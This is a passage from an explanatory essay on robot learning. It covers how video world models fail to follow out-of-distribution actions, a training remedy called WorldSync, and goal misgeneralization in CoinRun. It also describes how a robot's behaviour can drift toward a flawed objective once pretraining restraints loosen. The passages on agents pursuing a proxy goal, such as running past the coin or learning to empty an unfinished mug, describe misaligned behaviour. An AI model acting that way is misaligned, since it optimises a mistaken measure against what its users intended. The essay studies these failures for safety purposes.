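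Modern simulators look far better, but have a similar weakness. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six, including DreamDojo and Cosmos 3, with a benchmark called WorldEcho. They trained each simulator on expert demonstrations of 50 two-armed tasks, then gave it 1,750 sequences of actions. These included expert actions, slightly altered expert actions, expert actions applied to a different starting scene, actions from a learned policy, and samples from everything the arms could do. A conventional physics simulator, RoboTwin, supplied the true outcome of each sequence.

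All six did worse on actions that didn't come from the experts. The generated arms strayed 1 to 3.5 cm further from the true path, on a measure that combines position and rotation. The share of videos with visible faults, such as a blurred or missing arm, rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Clean videos in which the arm doesn't follow the command are more worrying than these faults, because a filter can catch a missing arm.

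Errors of this size matter because a gripper that is 3 cm off misses the handle of a mug. They also affect LeCun's guardrails, which score the predicted state rather than the real one. If the model wrongly predicts that a clumsy grasp will succeed, the guardrail against broken glasses is never triggered. LeCun would object that Chen and colleagues tested video generators, since he says world models should not be video generators. A model that predicts abstract representations may do better, but it also learns from recordings and must extrapolate to actions they don't contain.

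Simulators can get failures wrong in other ways. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares real and simulated failures of the same task. In one example, the robot stacked two blocks that it should have placed in a row, while the simulator showed it failing to pick one up. An agent practising in that simulator would learn to correct its grasp, when its actual error was where it put the blocks.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, WorldSync, trains the simulator on a much wider range of actions, including unsuccessful ones. It also uses pairs of recordings that start from the same scene but involve different actions, $A$ and $B$, and adds the loss

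$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IE}} = \left\lVert (v_\theta^A - v_\theta^B) - (x_0^B - x_0^A) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $x_0^A$ and $x_0^B$ are the true videos in compressed form, and $v_\theta^A$ and $v_\theta^B$ are the directions the model gives for turning the same noise into each. Everything except the action is identical, so the model can lower this loss only by learning how the action changes the video.

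The wider data improved all six existing simulators. Chen and colleagues then trained robot policies in either WorldSync or Ctrl-World, an existing simulator they had trained on expert demonstrations. Each figure comes from 25 trials on a real robot.

| Task | Before practice | After practice in Ctrl-World | After practice in WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
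| Moving bread | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Collecting pens | 72% | 64% | 88% |

The pen policy apparently got worse from training in the less accurate simulator, though a drop of two successes in 25 trials could be chance. WorldSync used both broader data and new losses, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped the robots. It does support the general idea that a simulator needs training on bad actions before anyone optimises a policy against it, and more pretraining on experts performing tasks well doesn't provide that.

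### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when its reward and its environment are both accurate. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with the platform game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). During training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before.

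The agent had learned something like "go right" instead of "get the coin". Both goals earn the same reward when the coin is always on the right, so nothing in training favoured the intended one. The agent remained fully competent, unlike the clumsy robot usually given as an example of failure in a new kitchen. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

The CoinRun agents began with random weights. If Wheaton's argument is right, a pretrained agent would do better, because it would already have the concept of a coin and could connect an instruction to it. A fair test would be to train two copies of one network with the same instruction and reward, one from pretrained weights and one from random weights, and then move the coin.

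The closest evidence from robots isn't encouraging. Jiang and colleagues tested policies that had started from pretrained models and learned by imitation instead of reward. The policies still kept reaching for the familiar sauce, for much the same reason. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare them with a version that wasn't pretrained, so pretraining may still have helped somewhat.

Varied training seems to matter more than pretraining here, although pretraining may reduce how much variety a robot needs. For the kitchen robot, training on a few breakfasts where an unfinished drink should be left in place might have the same effect as moving the coins did.

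### How long early knowledge can hold out

Robots still get little reinforcement learning compared with their earlier training. In the collar test, π∗0.6 practised for at most about 67 hours, if every attempt ran to its 200-second limit, after training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Amin and colleagues also restart from the pretrained model after each round instead of continuing from the latest one, because they found this helps prevent drift. They keep the recordings from earlier rounds, but changes to the weights don't accumulate. This is a simpler way to preserve the early knowledge than Video PreTraining's fading penalty.

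Neither precaution suits a robot that is meant to go far beyond its demonstrations. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, which an agent can't easily do if it always returns to its starting point. As practice grows, developers have a commercial reason to loosen the restraints. The robot's behaviour then depends less on what it learned first and more on what the objective measures, including any mistakes in the objective. Learning knowledge first therefore can't be expected to protect against a bad objective for very long.

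Pretraining can also help with the objective itself. π∗0.6's value function starts from a smaller pretrained vision-language model, and Amin and colleagues keep some web data in its training. A value function that can already recognise an unfinished drink should need fewer examples to learn that throwing one away is a failure. But it learns to predict the raters' verdicts, so it will use that knowledge only if somebody marks such attempts as failures. Pretraining probably means that this correction takes fewer labelled examples, but not zero, and people have to supply them while the robot is still training, before it learns to empty the mug quickly and well.
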